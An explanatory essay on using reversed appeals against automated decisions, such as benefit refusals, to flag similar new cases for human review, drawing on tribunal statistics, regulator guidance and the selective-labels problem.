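# Using Successful Appeals Against Automated Decisions to Refer Likely Errors to People

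## How a reversed decision can send later cases to a person

Computer systems now make many decisions about people without a human judging the case first, such as whether a claimant gets a benefit, a post stays online, or a driver may keep working. These are called automated decisions. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber for automatically suspending drivers who had low customer ratings or whom the company suspected of fraud. Uber is contesting the fine.

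People affected by an automated decision can often object to it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) compares laws from several jurisdictions, including the European Union, Brazil and Uganda. Among the most common safeguards in these laws is the right to have a human review a decision after the system has made it. A request for such a review is an appeal. An appeal leads to a reversal when a new decision in the appellant's favour replaces the old one.

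On its own, a reversal helps only the person who appealed. The next applicant in the same circumstances gets the same refusal and has to appeal too. But the reversal is also evidence about the system, and an organisation can use it to identify similar new cases and refer them to a person before the decision takes effect. No published field trial seems to have tested the whole process, from a successful appeal to the outcome of a referred case, so the argument for it relies on evidence about the individual steps.

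### The loop, stage by stage

In a hypothetical example, an agency issues 100,000 automated refusals a year, of which 10,000 are wrong. One type of case, T, accounts for 10,000 of the refusals, and 3,000 of those are wrong. The error rate is 30% for T and just under 8% for all other cases (7,000 of 90,000). The agency doesn't know how many refusals are wrong. It sees only refusals, appeals and rulings, from which it can compute a reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that reviewers reverse. This is different from the share of all decisions that are wrong.

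For example, suppose T covers people who recently changed jobs and whose wage records are out of date. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) considers a similar hypothetical, in which someone who qualifies for benefits is refused them because of outdated official data.

The loop has six stages. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, has set out what it expects for several of these stages in *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems* and in a draft on automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026).

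1. The system refuses an application and the refusal takes effect.
2. The applicant appeals. Under the ICO's draft, organisations must give people the chance to supply information that the decision missed.
3. A person rules on the appeal. The reviewer needs the authority to change the outcome, and needs to see both the data the system used and whatever the appellant has added.
4. The agency stores the reversal. The ICO already expects a record of whether someone contested a decision and whether the organisation changed it. For the later stages a bare "overturned" is too thin: the record should also hold the system's inputs, the reviewer's reason and the evidence that settled the matter.
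5. A new application arrives and the system reaches a provisional refusal. A search compares the case with the stored reversals. This can be a hand-written rule ("any refusal of type T"), a lookup of the most similar past cases, or an error predictor, meaning a second model that estimates the probability that the first system's decision is wrong.
6. If the match is close enough, the refusal waits and a person examines the case first.

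*Guarded Commits* (2026), a design for adding human approvals to language-model workflows, is a small precedent for the fourth stage. It includes a log that pairs each system proposal with what the human approved or changed, so that recurring fixes can become automatic checks. The design treats disagreement as a proxy for the outcome of review, not a measure of correctness. The same caution applies to reversals because reviewers also make mistakes.

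The closest live example of stages four and five comes from online retail. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a system for handling sellers' appeals on a large e-commerce platform, where a second reviewer may overturn a first reviewer's rejection of an appeal. The system breaks each past case into the evidence, the checks a reviewer ran on it, the criteria those checks addressed, and the decision. It also marks where the second reviewer's reasoning overrode the first's. For a newly rejected appeal, it retrieves the 20 most similar cases and narrows them to five. It then searches the new file for evidence to support the checks that resolved those earlier disputes. If a critical check lacks evidence, the system requests the missing item, such as an original purchase invoice. The underlying language model needs no retraining.

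In its first 136 live cases, the system agreed with the second reviewer 132 times and never approved a seller whom the reviewer kept blocked. This result is encouraging but narrow, because it measures agreement with a reviewer, the sample is small, and every case had already gone through an appeal and a rejection. Nobody in the study selected new automated decisions for a person to check.

### Why refer cases when one could retrain the system

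An agency can respond to a reversal in any or all of three ways. It can correct the appellant's case. It can add the corrected decision to the training data and retrain the deciding system so that it decides differently. It can also train a separate referral rule, which leaves the deciding system unchanged and outputs only whether a person should see a case.

Retraining the model is the obvious choice. The ICO suggests it where reviewers regularly change decisions, along with collecting better data or changing the features the model uses. A referral rule is also worth having, for two reasons.

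One reason not to retrain the deciding system on reversed decisions is that there are few of them. The ICO's guidance says that a single wrong record in a training set hardly affects a model's accuracy, because it is one data point among many. For the same reason, a few hundred corrected cases of type T would barely affect a model trained on 100,000 refusals a year and all the approvals. Engineers can give the corrected cases extra weight, but then the model depends heavily on a small group of people who happened to appeal. A referral rule has to learn from the same small set of cases, but its errors do less harm. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary review and some delay, while a deciding system that learns the wrong lesson makes wrong decisions.

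The other reason is that the system's data may not contain the fact that decided the appeal. Du and colleagues found that second reviewers often overturned a rejection because they had run extra checks, rather than because they reasoned better about the same file. On average, overturned cases involved 144% more verification actions than rejections that stood. Du and colleagues describe predicting the second reviewer's ruling from the first reviewer's evidence as an impossible inference task for a model.

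Suppose that in type T, a stale wage record looks exactly like a current one in the agency's data. No version of the system can then distinguish the 3,000 wrong refusals from the 7,000 right ones, so it has to treat all 10,000 cases alike. Refusing everyone makes 3,000 errors and approving everyone makes 7,000, so if the two kinds of error count equally, even a system retrained on perfect labels would still refuse everyone.

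Let *p* be the probability that a refusal is wrong, given the recorded data. If wrong refusals and wrong approvals are equally bad, retraining changes the decision only when *p* exceeds 1/2. Referral is worthwhile when *p* × *b* > *c*, where *b* is the value of catching a wrong refusal and *c* is the cost of a review. At *p* = 0.3, *b* must be more than about 3.3 times *c*. The calculation assumes that the reviewer can find the missing fact, for instance by asking the applicant for a recent payslip, because a reviewer with only the system's data could not judge the case any better than the system.

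When an agency knows what is wrong with a system's design, fixing it is better than referring the affected cases to people. One example from the ICO is a model that groups ages into broad bands such as 20–39, where people may only question whether the bands are valid once somebody challenges a decision. Redrawing the bands would be better than paying people to catch the resulting errors year after year. If mistakes are grave or frequent, the ICO expects immediate steps, including suspending the system if necessary.

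The evidence so far is against showing a language model the reversed case alongside a new one and letting it decide. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, gave models a written policy, a borderline request and three similar past cases, then changed only the recorded outcomes of the past cases. On 65 requests under paraphrases of nine public policies, switching the outcomes from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by about 42 percentage points in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and about 33 in GPT-5.6 Luna. DeepSeek approved one refund request in none of six tries with the "deny" records and in all six with the "approve" records.

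The effect depended heavily on how similar the past cases were to the current request. In a separate run with DeepSeek, it fell from 43 points to 9 when the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. Retrieval systems look for near-copies of the current request, so they are likely to supply the cases that have the larger effect. A mistaken reversal in the store could therefore change the decisions in a series of similar cases. If the same record only triggers a referral, a person still has to judge each case on its facts.

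### Cohen and colleagues on humans only on appeal

Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) make the fullest argument for involving people in an automated process through appeals, in *How AI can learn from the law*. They take most of their examples from medicine. They propose that the machine decide every case and that a human review a decision only if an affected party asks. They model this on the way appeal courts relate to trial courts, though their reviewers would usually work for the organisation that runs the system.

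Their plainest reason is cost, since expert time is scarce and most decisions would never be appealed. They also argue that adding a human at the first stage can make decisions worse, because people are less reliable than algorithms and can take in biased information about the case. Appeals would also give people a voice. In their example, software ranks embryos for fertility treatment. A young patient who can afford another cycle may accept the ranking, while an older patient with few eggs left has strong grounds to want an embryologist's opinion. They add that moral questions get more careful attention on appeal.

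Cohen and colleagues argue that appeals can reveal relevant variables that a model's designers left out, because the person affected by a decision knows things about the case that the model does not. Some of these are what psychologists call broken-leg cues, facts that are decisive when they occur but too rare for a statistical model to include. The name comes from Paul Meehl's example of a professor whom a formula expects to go to the cinema, but who has just broken a leg. Cohen and colleagues' example is a kidney patient in Hawaii, who lives so far from the mainland that the usual allowance for an organ's travel time does not fit.

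They also argue that some faults are visible only when many errors are compared. They cite a hospital algorithm that used the cost of past care as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients in its data had cost less to treat at the same level of need, so the algorithm recommended fewer resources for them. A reviewer might notice nothing odd in a single file but could see the pattern across hundreds. They therefore suggest consolidating similar appeals, as courts join related claims, and sending them to a specialist team whose rulings could guide developers as precedent guides courts. In the agency's case, one overturned refusal of type T looks like a clerical mistake, but fifty with the same outdated wage record look like a fault in the process.

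The proposal acknowledges that there is little direct evidence comparing different ways of placing humans in such systems. It also raises the concern that well-resourced people will appeal more, and suggests free "appeal assistants" to address this. A more important limit here is that it would use appeals to improve the model and produce norms, but does not propose holding back similar decisions in the meantime. Until somebody fixes the model, every new applicant in T will still be refused before getting a hearing.

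### Three places to put the human

The usual alternative to referral is a human check on every case. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine people and machines, calls this "human overseeing", in which the machine produces an output and a person accepts or rejects it. The survey contrasts this with "learn to abstain", in which an additional machine step assigns each case to either the machine or a person. Referral belongs in this second category. Learning to defer is a related but more elaborate family of methods that train the assignment and the decisions together.

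Evidence on universal review is mixed. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) audited 92 randomly sampled requests for default judgment, in which a court rules against a party that has not responded. Six had defects serious enough for rejection, but the court had rejected none of the 92 on the requirements the audit checked. These were legal filings, not automated decisions, but they show that routine human review can let serious errors through. Caseworkers may also feel pressure to agree with the machine. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* suggests this is particularly likely if they must write a justification each time they depart from its advice.

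*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports contrary evidence from a study of staff who screened calls to a child maltreatment hotline with the help of a risk score. The screeners followed the tool less often when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The claim by Cohen and colleagues that humans at the first stage often do harm is therefore too strong as a general rule, since some professionals who have their own information about a case do catch the machine's mistakes.

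The claim about trust is also less settled than it looks. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) showed 223 participants a scenario in which a city uses an automated system to look for illegal holiday rentals. Participants rated a human who weighed the system's flags and made the final decision as more able and more benevolent than the system alone. Because that human was involved before the decision was made, the result supports early involvement at least as much as it supports appeals.

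The table compares the three arrangements for the agency. Its last column is an upper limit because it assumes that reviewers catch every error in the cases they see.

| Where the human enters | Reviews before a refusal takes effect | Wrong refusals a reviewer could stop in time |
|---|---|---|
| Every case | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Only on appeal | 0 | 0 |
| Referral of type T, with appeals for everyone | 10,000 | 3,000 |

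Referring T takes a tenth of the reviews and finds three-tenths of the errors. Ten thousand reviews of randomly chosen refusals would find about 1,000 errors. Timing also matters, because under the ICO draft an organisation has up to a month to act on a challenge and can take two more if the request is complex. Someone who wins on appeal may therefore have gone three months without the money.

Referral cannot replace the right to appeal. The ICO's draft separates human involvement, which happens while a decision is being made, from human intervention, which a person requests afterwards. Spot checks do not satisfy the duty to offer intervention, because the person affected does not start them. The same reasoning would seem to apply to referral. The agency also needs appeals to find the next cluster of errors, since up to 7,000 wrong refusals a year would remain among the other 90,000 even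 with T referred.

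## What a reversal shows about the original decision

In their study of seller appeals, Du and colleagues describe a case they call typical of those that reviewers overturned. An online marketplace took action against a seller after a customer received food three months past its expiry date. The seller appealed and won after three stages and 107 days. The customer's complaint was true and stayed on file throughout, but the reviewers changed the outcome because purchase records, a warehouse inspection and a check with the supplier pointed to an isolated incident, with one defect against 4,523 compliant transactions.

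If the marketplace stored this reversal simply as an error, an error predictor trained on it would rate decisions based on accurate complaints as more likely to be wrong. A reversal shows only that a later decision-maker reached a different result. The reason for the reversal determines whether a person should see similar cases first.

### Seven causes of a reversal

The table uses the benefits agency as its example. The responses in the last column are inferences from what each cause implies about the next case, and no trial seems to have compared them.

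| Cause | Example | What to do with similar new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | The wage record was out of date | Refer them until the agency repairs the data source |
| Wrong rule | The system counts a tax refund as income, although the law excludes it | Correct the rule and reopen past refusals; refer new cases in the meantime |
| Wrong inference | The file is accurate, but the model mistakes two part-time jobs for two full-time ones | Retrain once there are enough examples; refer until then |
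| New evidence | The applicant produces a letter that the agency never had | Refer them, and ask for the letter before deciding |
| Changed policy | The income limit rose between the refusal and the appeal | Leave them alone once the system applies the new limit |
| Same facts, weighed differently | Two reviewers disagree about how far to trust an employer's statement | Refer them if most reviewers would reverse; otherwise leave them alone and clarify the standard |
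| Concession | The agency pays a small claim because a hearing would cost more | Leave them alone, and keep the reversal out of the training data |

Of these causes, retraining suits only a wrong inference, because there the file already held everything the system needed.

Policy changes can badly distort appeal statistics. *User Appeals*, a guide for online platform moderators by the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), notes that reviewers may judge an appeal under the current policy even if the original decision was made under an older one. This spares the platform from training staff in past versions, but it can cause large spikes in the statistics. An organisation that counted those reversals as errors would conclude that its system had suddenly got worse, even though the system had correctly applied the policy in force at the time.

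Concessions are harder to spot because the file may show only that the appellant won. Repeated concessions on one type of refusal still deserve attention, since the agency may be conceding cases it expects to lose. The agency could ask a reviewer to decide a sample of these cases on the merits.

### The reasons UK tribunals gave

In July 2012 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which administers benefits in Great Britain, began a pilot with the tribunals that hear appeals against its decisions. Judges who overturned a decision could choose a main reason from a drop-down list. DWP's *Social Security and Child Support Tribunal hearings* (2012) covers the 28,111 appeals that tribunals allowed between 9 July and 31 October. The judges attributed 40.5% of them to "cogent" oral evidence from the appellant, 15.1% to a different conclusion on substantially the same facts, 8.1% to new documents,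 0.3% to a misapplied law, and 0.3% to a significant error in a medical or functional report. They gave no reason for the other 35.7%. Oral evidence accounts for about 63% of the cases with a reason.

Officials probably made clear mistakes more often than the very low rate in these figures suggests. DWP reconsiders a disputed decision before the case goes to a tribunal and can change it then, so the plainest mistakes may never have reached a judge. The list also allowed only one main reason. And "a different conclusion on substantially the same facts" could cover either an absurd inference by the official or a defensible choice in a close case.

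The category of oral evidence is ambiguous too. In July 2013 a member of the public asked DWP for evidence to support a minister's claim in Parliament that most overturned decisions resulted from new information. DWP cited the pilot in its reply, *Freedom of Information request 3183/2013* (2013), and explained that oral evidence "could include" new evidence. Even if all the oral evidence was new, oral evidence and new documents together account for 48.6% of the allowed appeals. They are a majority only if cases with no recorded reason are excluded.

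An appellant who tells the panel how far she can walk may be adding a fact, or she may be repeating what she wrote on the form and persuading the panel that it is true. A better form might have prevented the appeal in the first case, but in the second someone had to hear her speak to be persuaded. A reviewer who reads only the file in a referred case could miss both kinds of error.

Later figures look quite different. *Personal Independence Payment* (Davies, 2024), a minister's written answer to Parliament, gives the recorded reasons for overturned decisions on one disability benefit. Oral evidence was the reason in 67% of cases in 2015 but only 37% in the first nine months of 2023, while the share attributed to a different conclusion on substantially the same facts rose from 13% to 56%. The share attributed to new documents had fallen to 1%. Officials may have become better at collecting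 evidence early, or judges may have changed how they used the categories, but the answer does not show which. Either way, the reason recorded for most of the recent reversals gives an agency little idea of what to look for in the next case.

### How much one reviewer's ruling is worth

In *Tribunal Decision-Making*, Genn and Thomas tested how much the outcome depends on the information and how much on the panel. They had 66 tribunal panels decide the same real appeal, about a disability benefit for a ten-year-old boy with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Among panels that read only the original papers, 24% allowed the appeal, compared with 60% of those that also watched a film of the hearing and 50% of those that read the papers with the information from the hearing added in writing.

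Better information therefore made a large difference. But panels that watched the same film still split 60 to 40, so whether this family won depended partly on who heard the case. Genn and Thomas chose a finely balanced appeal to divide opinion, and they warn against taking the split as evidence of general inconsistency. Only 30 panels decided either paper version, so the gap between 50% and 60% could easily be chance.

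Some simple arithmetic shows what inconsistent reviewers do to the data. Let *e* be the share of appealed decisions that are wrong, *s* the probability that a reviewer reverses a wrong decision, and *f* the probability that a reviewer reverses a right one. Then:

- the reversal rate is *r* = *es* + (1 − *e*)*f*
- the probability that a reversed decision was wrong is *es*/*r*.

Suppose that reviewers judge nine cases in ten correctly (*s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1) and, for simplicity, that appellants are a random sample of the people refused. In the agency's type T, where 30% of refusals are wrong, the reversal rate is 34%, and 79% of reversals correct an error. Among other refusals, where just under 8% are wrong, the reversal rate is 16%, and only 43% of reversals do. Even with fairly reliable reviewers, most reversals outside T would replace a correct refusal with a mistaken approval.

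Reversal rates also understate the difference between the groups. T's reversal rate is about twice the rate elsewhere, but its error rate is nearly four times as high. Reversal rates still rank the groups correctly, but only because reviewers are equally strict with both. If reviewers were more lenient towards a sympathetic group outside T, with *f* = 0.3, that group's reversal rate would be about 35%, and it would look as error-prone as T even though its error rate was only about a quarter of T's.

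If a second reviewer decides the same file without knowing the first reviewer's ruling and also reverses the original decision, the probability of a real error outside T rises from 43% to about 87%. This assumes that the two reviewers make mistakes independently. Colleagues with the same training often don't, so the actual increase would be smaller.

### Fresh decisions and corrections of clear error

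The values of *s* and *f* depend on the legal standard and the reviewer's skill. Under a fresh review, the reviewer decides the case anew. *ESA Appeal Outcomes*, a publication on a British sickness benefit, describes a tribunal that considers any evidence, establishes the facts and then applies the law. The tribunal must decide on the facts as they stood on the date of the original decision, but it may use later evidence to infer them. A reversal by such a tribunal means it judged the case differently, perhaps with more information.

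Other reviewers intervene only on particular grounds. In the US, the Social Security Administration's Appeals Council reviews disability decisions by administrative law judges. *A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015) lists its main grounds for review: an apparent abuse of discretion, an error of law, findings without substantial evidence, or a broad question of policy or procedure. The Council also considers new evidence if it is material and relates to the period before the judge's decision. It then weighs the whole record again and takes up the case if the decision now goes against the weight of the evidence. An appeal can therefore succeed even though the judge decided correctly on the evidence then available.

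A stricter test makes each reversal more informative and each upheld decision less so. Suppose reviewers of the refusals outside T reverse only half of the wrong ones and 1% of the right ones. About 81% of reversals would then correct errors, up from 43% under the fresh review. But about 4% of the upheld refusals would be wrong, compared with just under 1% before. If an error predictor were trained to treat every upheld refusal as correct, more of those training labels would be wrong under the stricter test.

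Many successful appeals on points of law also leave the outcome open. In the Upper Tribunal's *SD v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, a British benefit case, the judge sent the claim back to a new tribunal and stressed that the successful appeal was no indication of how that tribunal would decide. The Appeals Council also sends back far more cases than it decides in the claimant's favour itself. According to *The Social Security Administration's Appeals Council Workloads* (SSA OIG, 2022), by the agency's inspector general, the Council returned 14.3% of the cases it dealt with in the 2014 fiscal year to a judge and decided 1.2% in the claimant's favour. Sending a case back is evidence of a flaw in the reasoning or procedure, but it isn't yet a reversal, so an agency should wait for the second decision before it labels the first one wrong.

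School admissions appeals distinguish unusually clearly between correcting mistakes and making exceptions. *School Choice with Appeals* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Ortega, 2026) studies systems in which an algorithm assigns children to schools and an independent panel hears appeals. In England, the panel must uphold an appeal if the child would have received a place under lawful and correctly applied criteria. Otherwise, it weighs the family's reasons against the harm an extra pupil would do to the school. Northern Ireland allows appeals only on the first ground.

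A win on the first ground reveals an error that may also have denied other children places, so similar cases need checking at once. A win on the second ground can happen even when the allocation was correct. In that case, the school was full, its places had gone to children with higher priority, and the panel decided to admit one more child. Retraining the system on such wins would teach it to overfill schools. They should not prompt changes unless appeals succeed so regularly for one kind of reason that it belongs in the admission criteria.

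The reversal rate does not distinguish these cases. In 2024/25, 9.7% of admission appeals succeeded for infant classes, where the law sets a limit of 30 pupils per teacher and panels must apply a stricter test, compared with 28.3% for other primary classes. The two groups may also bring different cases, so the stricter test may not explain the whole gap. Success rates for secondary schools ranged from zero in some local authorities to 95.1% in Sunderland, where 39 of 41 appeals succeeded. Cerrone and colleagues take this wide variation as a sign that areas interpret the rules differently. Someone who read the success rates as error rates would conclude that Sunderland's admissions decisions were almost always wrong.

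Cerrone and colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment with 1,022 participants. One of its assignment procedures, deferred acceptance, never rejects a child from a school in favour of someone with lower priority there, so appeals that could only correct such rejections left its assignments unchanged. Other appeals succeeded at random, to represent panels' unpredictable balancing. These sometimes upset a sound assignment, left places empty and gave other participants new grounds for complaint.

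### What a useful record holds

A single field for the main reason, as in the British pilot, leaves out too much information. Du and colleagues use a record that distinguishes two situations that would look the same if only the reversal were recorded. In an "action gap", a necessary check is missing, so the case needs more information. In a "factor conflict", reviewers draw different conclusions, as when one treats an ambiguous match in a supplier registry as insufficient proof and another accepts it as reasonable confirmation.

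The finding that overturned cases involved many more verification steps comes from only 27 test cases, 19 of which were overturned. The overturned cases averaged 4.89 steps, and the other eight averaged 2.00. The overturned cases also contained more recorded facts, 15.7 on average against 11.7. The extra checks may well have uncovered the facts that changed the outcome. But reviewers may also document more when they overrule a colleague, in which case the overturn explains some of the difference.

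The test set is too small to rank the methods reliably. The full system agreed with the second reviewer in 95.8% of cases, a language model alone in 70.8%, and a model given similar past cases as plain text in 63.0%. Du and colleagues conclude that unstructured past cases make the model worse. But the first two percentages correspond to 23 and 17 right answers out of 24, and the third to 17 out of 27. If those were the totals, the model got the same number right with and without the past cases. Approving every seller would have been right in 19 of the 27 cases, or 70%. Approvals were also more common in the test set than in live use, where only 48 of the first 136 cases ended in approval.

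For an agency that wants to refer similar cases later, a workable record would contain:

- the inputs exactly as the system read them, because somebody will eventually correct the old wage record, and a predictor trained on the corrected file would learn from facts that the system never had
- the version of the system and of the policy, so that the agency can discard reversals of faults it has since fixed
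- the standard of review, and whether the reviewer replaced the decision or sent it back
- every reason for the outcome, with the main one marked, including "no error in the original decision"
- any new evidence, with its date and a note on whether the agency could have asked for it earlier
- the checks that the reviewer carried out.

The agency can use these items to test some explanations directly. It first runs the stored version of the system on the stored inputs, which should reproduce the refusal. Then it corrects the faulty fact or adds the missing one and runs the system again. An approval means the logic worked and the information was wrong or incomplete. A second refusal suggests that the problem lies with the rule, the inference or the reviewer, and a blind second review can help determine which. The test does not work when the system has no input for the decisive evidence, such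 as an appellant's account of her daily life.

The appeal form affects how much of this an agency can collect. TSPA observes that a link from the decision notice to the appeal can supply most of the basic data automatically. A free-text box lets people explain what went wrong, though some of what they write will be false. Reviewers also need that context. Repeating the original process during review keeps decisions consistent but makes the original mistake more likely to go uncorrected.

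### How the Appeals Council coded its findings

The Appeals Council built a record of this kind for decisions made by people. Ray and Lubbers write that its members had long recognised the mistakes judges kept making but had no data to prove a pattern. The most common reasons for sending cases back hardly changed over the years, so returning cases one at a time evidently taught the judges little.

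Some members mapped the agency's rules as a decision tree with about 2,000 possible outcomes. In March 2008 the Council introduced software that asks its staff questions based on that tree. There are more than 500 questions, but a legal analyst answers only those that apply to the case. The answers show whether the judge considered each required issue in the proper order. By 2012 the Council distinguished about 170 types of error. From 2009 it also recorded why federal courts sent cases back.

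The codes helped distinguish a judge's mistake from an unclear rule. If one judge repeatedly made the same error, the Council could send that judge a training module explaining the policy and how it was commonly misapplied. If nearly all judges struggled with the same provision, the wording was more likely to be the cause, and the agency could clarify it. A model's errors need the same diagnosis but a different remedy, because judges can read feedback and change their habits, whereas somebody has to retrain or rewrite a model.

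The Council also changed its training for its own new analysts, replacing lectures with case exercises and cutting classroom time from eight weeks to six. The time analysts needed to become proficient fell from 18 months to about five.

The share of cases that the Council sent back to judges fell from 21.8% in the 2010 fiscal year to 14.3% in 2014. Among judges with both high caseloads and high award rates, the proportion of decisions with quality problems fell from 66% in 2010 to 28% in 2013, according to an inspector general's report that Ray and Lubbers cite. They credit the data programme with much of the improvement. But Ray was a senior official at the Council and helped to build the software, and there was no comparison group. The agency also limited some judges' caseloads and monitored them more closely in the same period. The share of cases sent back is also a weak measure because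 faster reviews may find fewer faults, and Council staff completed about 146 reviews per employee in 2013, compared with 100 in 2011.

Federal courts provide an outside check, and the gains there did not last. Cases sent back by the courts fell from 49.5% of new court filings in 2010 to 37.2% in 2013, then returned to 47.4% in 2014. SSA OIG found an average of 48% from 2014 to 2020 and noted that the rate had been around 50% for decades. The Council's own rate fell to 10.4% in 2017 but was back at 14.6% by 2020. The effect on policy is easier to trace. SSA OIG credits the data with prompting changes to regulations and cites a revised ruling on how judges should evaluate claimants' symptoms.

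From the 2011 fiscal year, the Council also had a new division review random samples of decisions that nobody had appealed, between about 3,700 and 7,100 a year. The division later worked with data scientists on software to pick out decisions that might contain one of the coded errors. But when Ray and Lubbers wrote, the random reviews had mainly covered awards, and the division was still hoping to add unappealed denials. The Council therefore had detailed data on appealed denials but no comparable sample of unappealed ones.

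## Who appeals and which errors stay hidden

Most organisations that hear appeals have the same gap in their data as the Appeals Council. When someone doesn't appeal a wrong refusal, nobody rules on it, and the file looks the same as one for a correct refusal. People may not know that they can appeal or what the agency got wrong, or they may have no time to find out. A referral rule built on reversals uses information only from people who appealed.

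### From errors to reversals

The earlier arithmetic treated appellants as a random sample of the people refused. In practice, people are more likely to appeal if they think the agency has made a mistake. Let *x* stand for what the agency has recorded about a case. For cases with those features, let:

- *e* be the chance that the refusal is wrong
- *a*₁ and *a*₀ be the chances that the person appeals a wrong refusal and a right one
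- *r*₁ and *r*₀ be the chances that those appeals succeed.

The last two are the *s* and *f* of the earlier formula, while *e* now covers all refusals, whether or not anyone appealed. A reversal either corrects a wrong refusal or replaces a right one by mistake, so:

P(reversal | *x*) = *e*·*a*₁·*r*₁ + (1 − *e*)·*a*₀·*r*₀

Suppose *e* is 10%, *a*₁ is 20%, *a*₀ is 2%, *r*₁ is 80% and *r*₀ is 10%. Then 10,000 of the agency's 100,000 refusals are wrong. These lead to 2,000 appeals, of which 1,600 succeed. The 90,000 correct refusals lead to 1,800 appeals, of which 180 succeed. The agency therefore receives 3,800 appeals and reverses 1,780 decisions, a reversal rate of 47%.

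That rate is nearly five times the true error rate. Yet the appeals have revealed only 1,600 of the 10,000 errors, or 16%. Of the other people wrongly refused, 400 appealed and lost, and 8,000 never appealed.

The agency can't calculate the error rate from these totals. If twice as many refusals (20,000) had been wrong, but people had appealed only 10% of the wrong ones and 2.25% of the right ones, the agency would still have received 3,800 appeals and reversed 1,780 decisions.

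### Two groups with the same error rate

Now suppose the refusals fall into two equal groups, A and B. About 10% of the refusals in each group are wrong, but people in group A appeal 30% of their wrong refusals and people in group B appeal only 10%. People in group A might have more help from advisers or more free time. Everything else stays the same.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 50,000 | 50,000 |
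| Wrong refusals | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 1,500 | 500 |
| Appeals against right refusals | 900 | 900 |
| Reversals | 1,290 | 490 |
| Reversal rate | 54% | 35% |
| Wrong refusals that nobody appealed | 3,500 | 4,500 |

An error predictor trained to treat each reversal as an error and every other refusal as correct would rate group A's refusals as about 2.6 times as likely to be wrong as group B's. If the agency then had people check the highest-scoring cases, most of the checks would go to group A, although group B has more undiscovered errors. Group B's refusals would have to be wrong about 30% of the time, as often as those of type T, to produce as many reversals as group A's.

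Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The correct answer is known only for cases that somebody's earlier choice picked out. Laqueur and Copus (2020), in *Machines Finding Injustice*, explain it as a mismatch between the cases a model learns from and the cases people apply it to. Lending has the same problem. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024) point out in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* that a bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. If an early model overrates the risk of one group, the bank lends less to that group, learns less about it and may repeat the mistake in the next model.

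Applicants decide whether to appeal, and their decisions depend partly on things the agency never recorded, including whether they know the refusal was wrong. Loans are simpler in this respect, because the bank decides who gets one and can look up why.

Wrong approvals are also almost entirely missing from the data, because people rarely appeal against a decision in their favour. An agency can therefore use reversals mainly to learn about wrong refusals.

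### Shavell's case for appeals

The difference between *a*₁ and *a*₀ makes the statistics hard to interpret, but it also makes appeals useful. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (1995) argued that litigants have information about mistaken decisions and that an appeals process lets society use it. This costs little because the higher tribunal hears only some of the cases. Appeals may therefore be a better way to reduce mistakes than spending more on improving every first decision.

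In the worked example, wrong refusals make up 10% of all refusals but 53% of the appealed ones. Reviewers would find 2,000 wrong refusals among the 3,800 appeals, compared with about 380 among 3,800 refusals drawn at random.

For appeals to separate wrong decisions from right ones this well, several things have to hold. Let *V* be what a successful appeal is worth to the applicant and *k* what it costs in money, time and worry. Only people with wrong refusals will appeal if

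*r*₀·*V* < *k* < *r*₁·*V*

With the success rates above and a benefit worth £2,000, appealing would have to cost between £200 and £1,600 for only wrongly refused people to appeal. Below £200, it would be worth appealing even for people who knew their refusal was right. Above £1,600, even wrongly refused people would not appeal.

No single fee or amount of effort can meet this condition for everyone, because a day spent on forms is a far greater burden for some people than for others. Small claims are also a problem. If the benefit is worth only £100, an appeal that takes £90 worth of somebody's time isn't worth making, however obvious the mistake. Laqueur and Copus note that a filing fee can screen cases by relying on litigants' own judgment, but raises concerns about inequality. They also see little sign that courts would set fees anywhere near the level needed for this screening to work.

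The applicant must also suspect that the decision was wrong. In court, both sides have usually heard the evidence, but someone whom a computer refused because of an old wage record may have no way of knowing that the record was old or that the system used it. A refusal letter that lists the data behind the decision would raise *a*₁ and might lower *a*₀, since people could also see when the data were right.

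Finally, reviewers have to judge the case itself. Shavell's model assumes that appeal judges decide only on what happened at trial and infer nothing from the decision to appeal, an assumption Edward Schwartz criticised (Shavell, 1996, *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*). The assumption matters because, if only wronged people appealed, a judge who knew this could reverse every decision without reading the file. Once that became known, people with weak cases would appeal too, and an appeal would no longer be much evidence of an error.

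### Huq's case for audits

In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq argues against relying on individual appeals. His main example is from 2020, when the International Baccalaureate cancelled its final exams because of the pandemic and estimated students' grades from coursework and past data. Huq expects wealthier families to be better able to appeal. If the estimates already favoured wealthy schools, appeals would raise some of the low grades at those schools and leave the inflated ones unchanged. The outcome could be less equal than if nobody could appeal.

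Huq also warns that appeals can increase the total number of errors. Parents of students who rightly received low grades, for example, might persuade a reviewer to raise them. Under the formula, appeals reduce errors only if *e*·*a*₁·*r*₁ is larger than (1 − *e*)·*a*₀·*r*₀. In the example, they correct 1,600 errors and create 180. But if people appealed 20% of correct refusals, the same rate as for wrong ones, reviewers would still correct 1,600 errors but create 1,800. So Shavell and Huq disagree largely about how much more likely people are to appeal when a decision is wrong. Shavell's argument is a theoretical model, and Huq's essay gives no data on who appeals.

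Huq would replace the right to have one's own case corrected with a right to "a well-calibrated instrument", enforced through mandatory audits or an ombudsman. An auditor would ask how often the system errs, which groups bear the errors, and whether the designer could have done better with the available technology.

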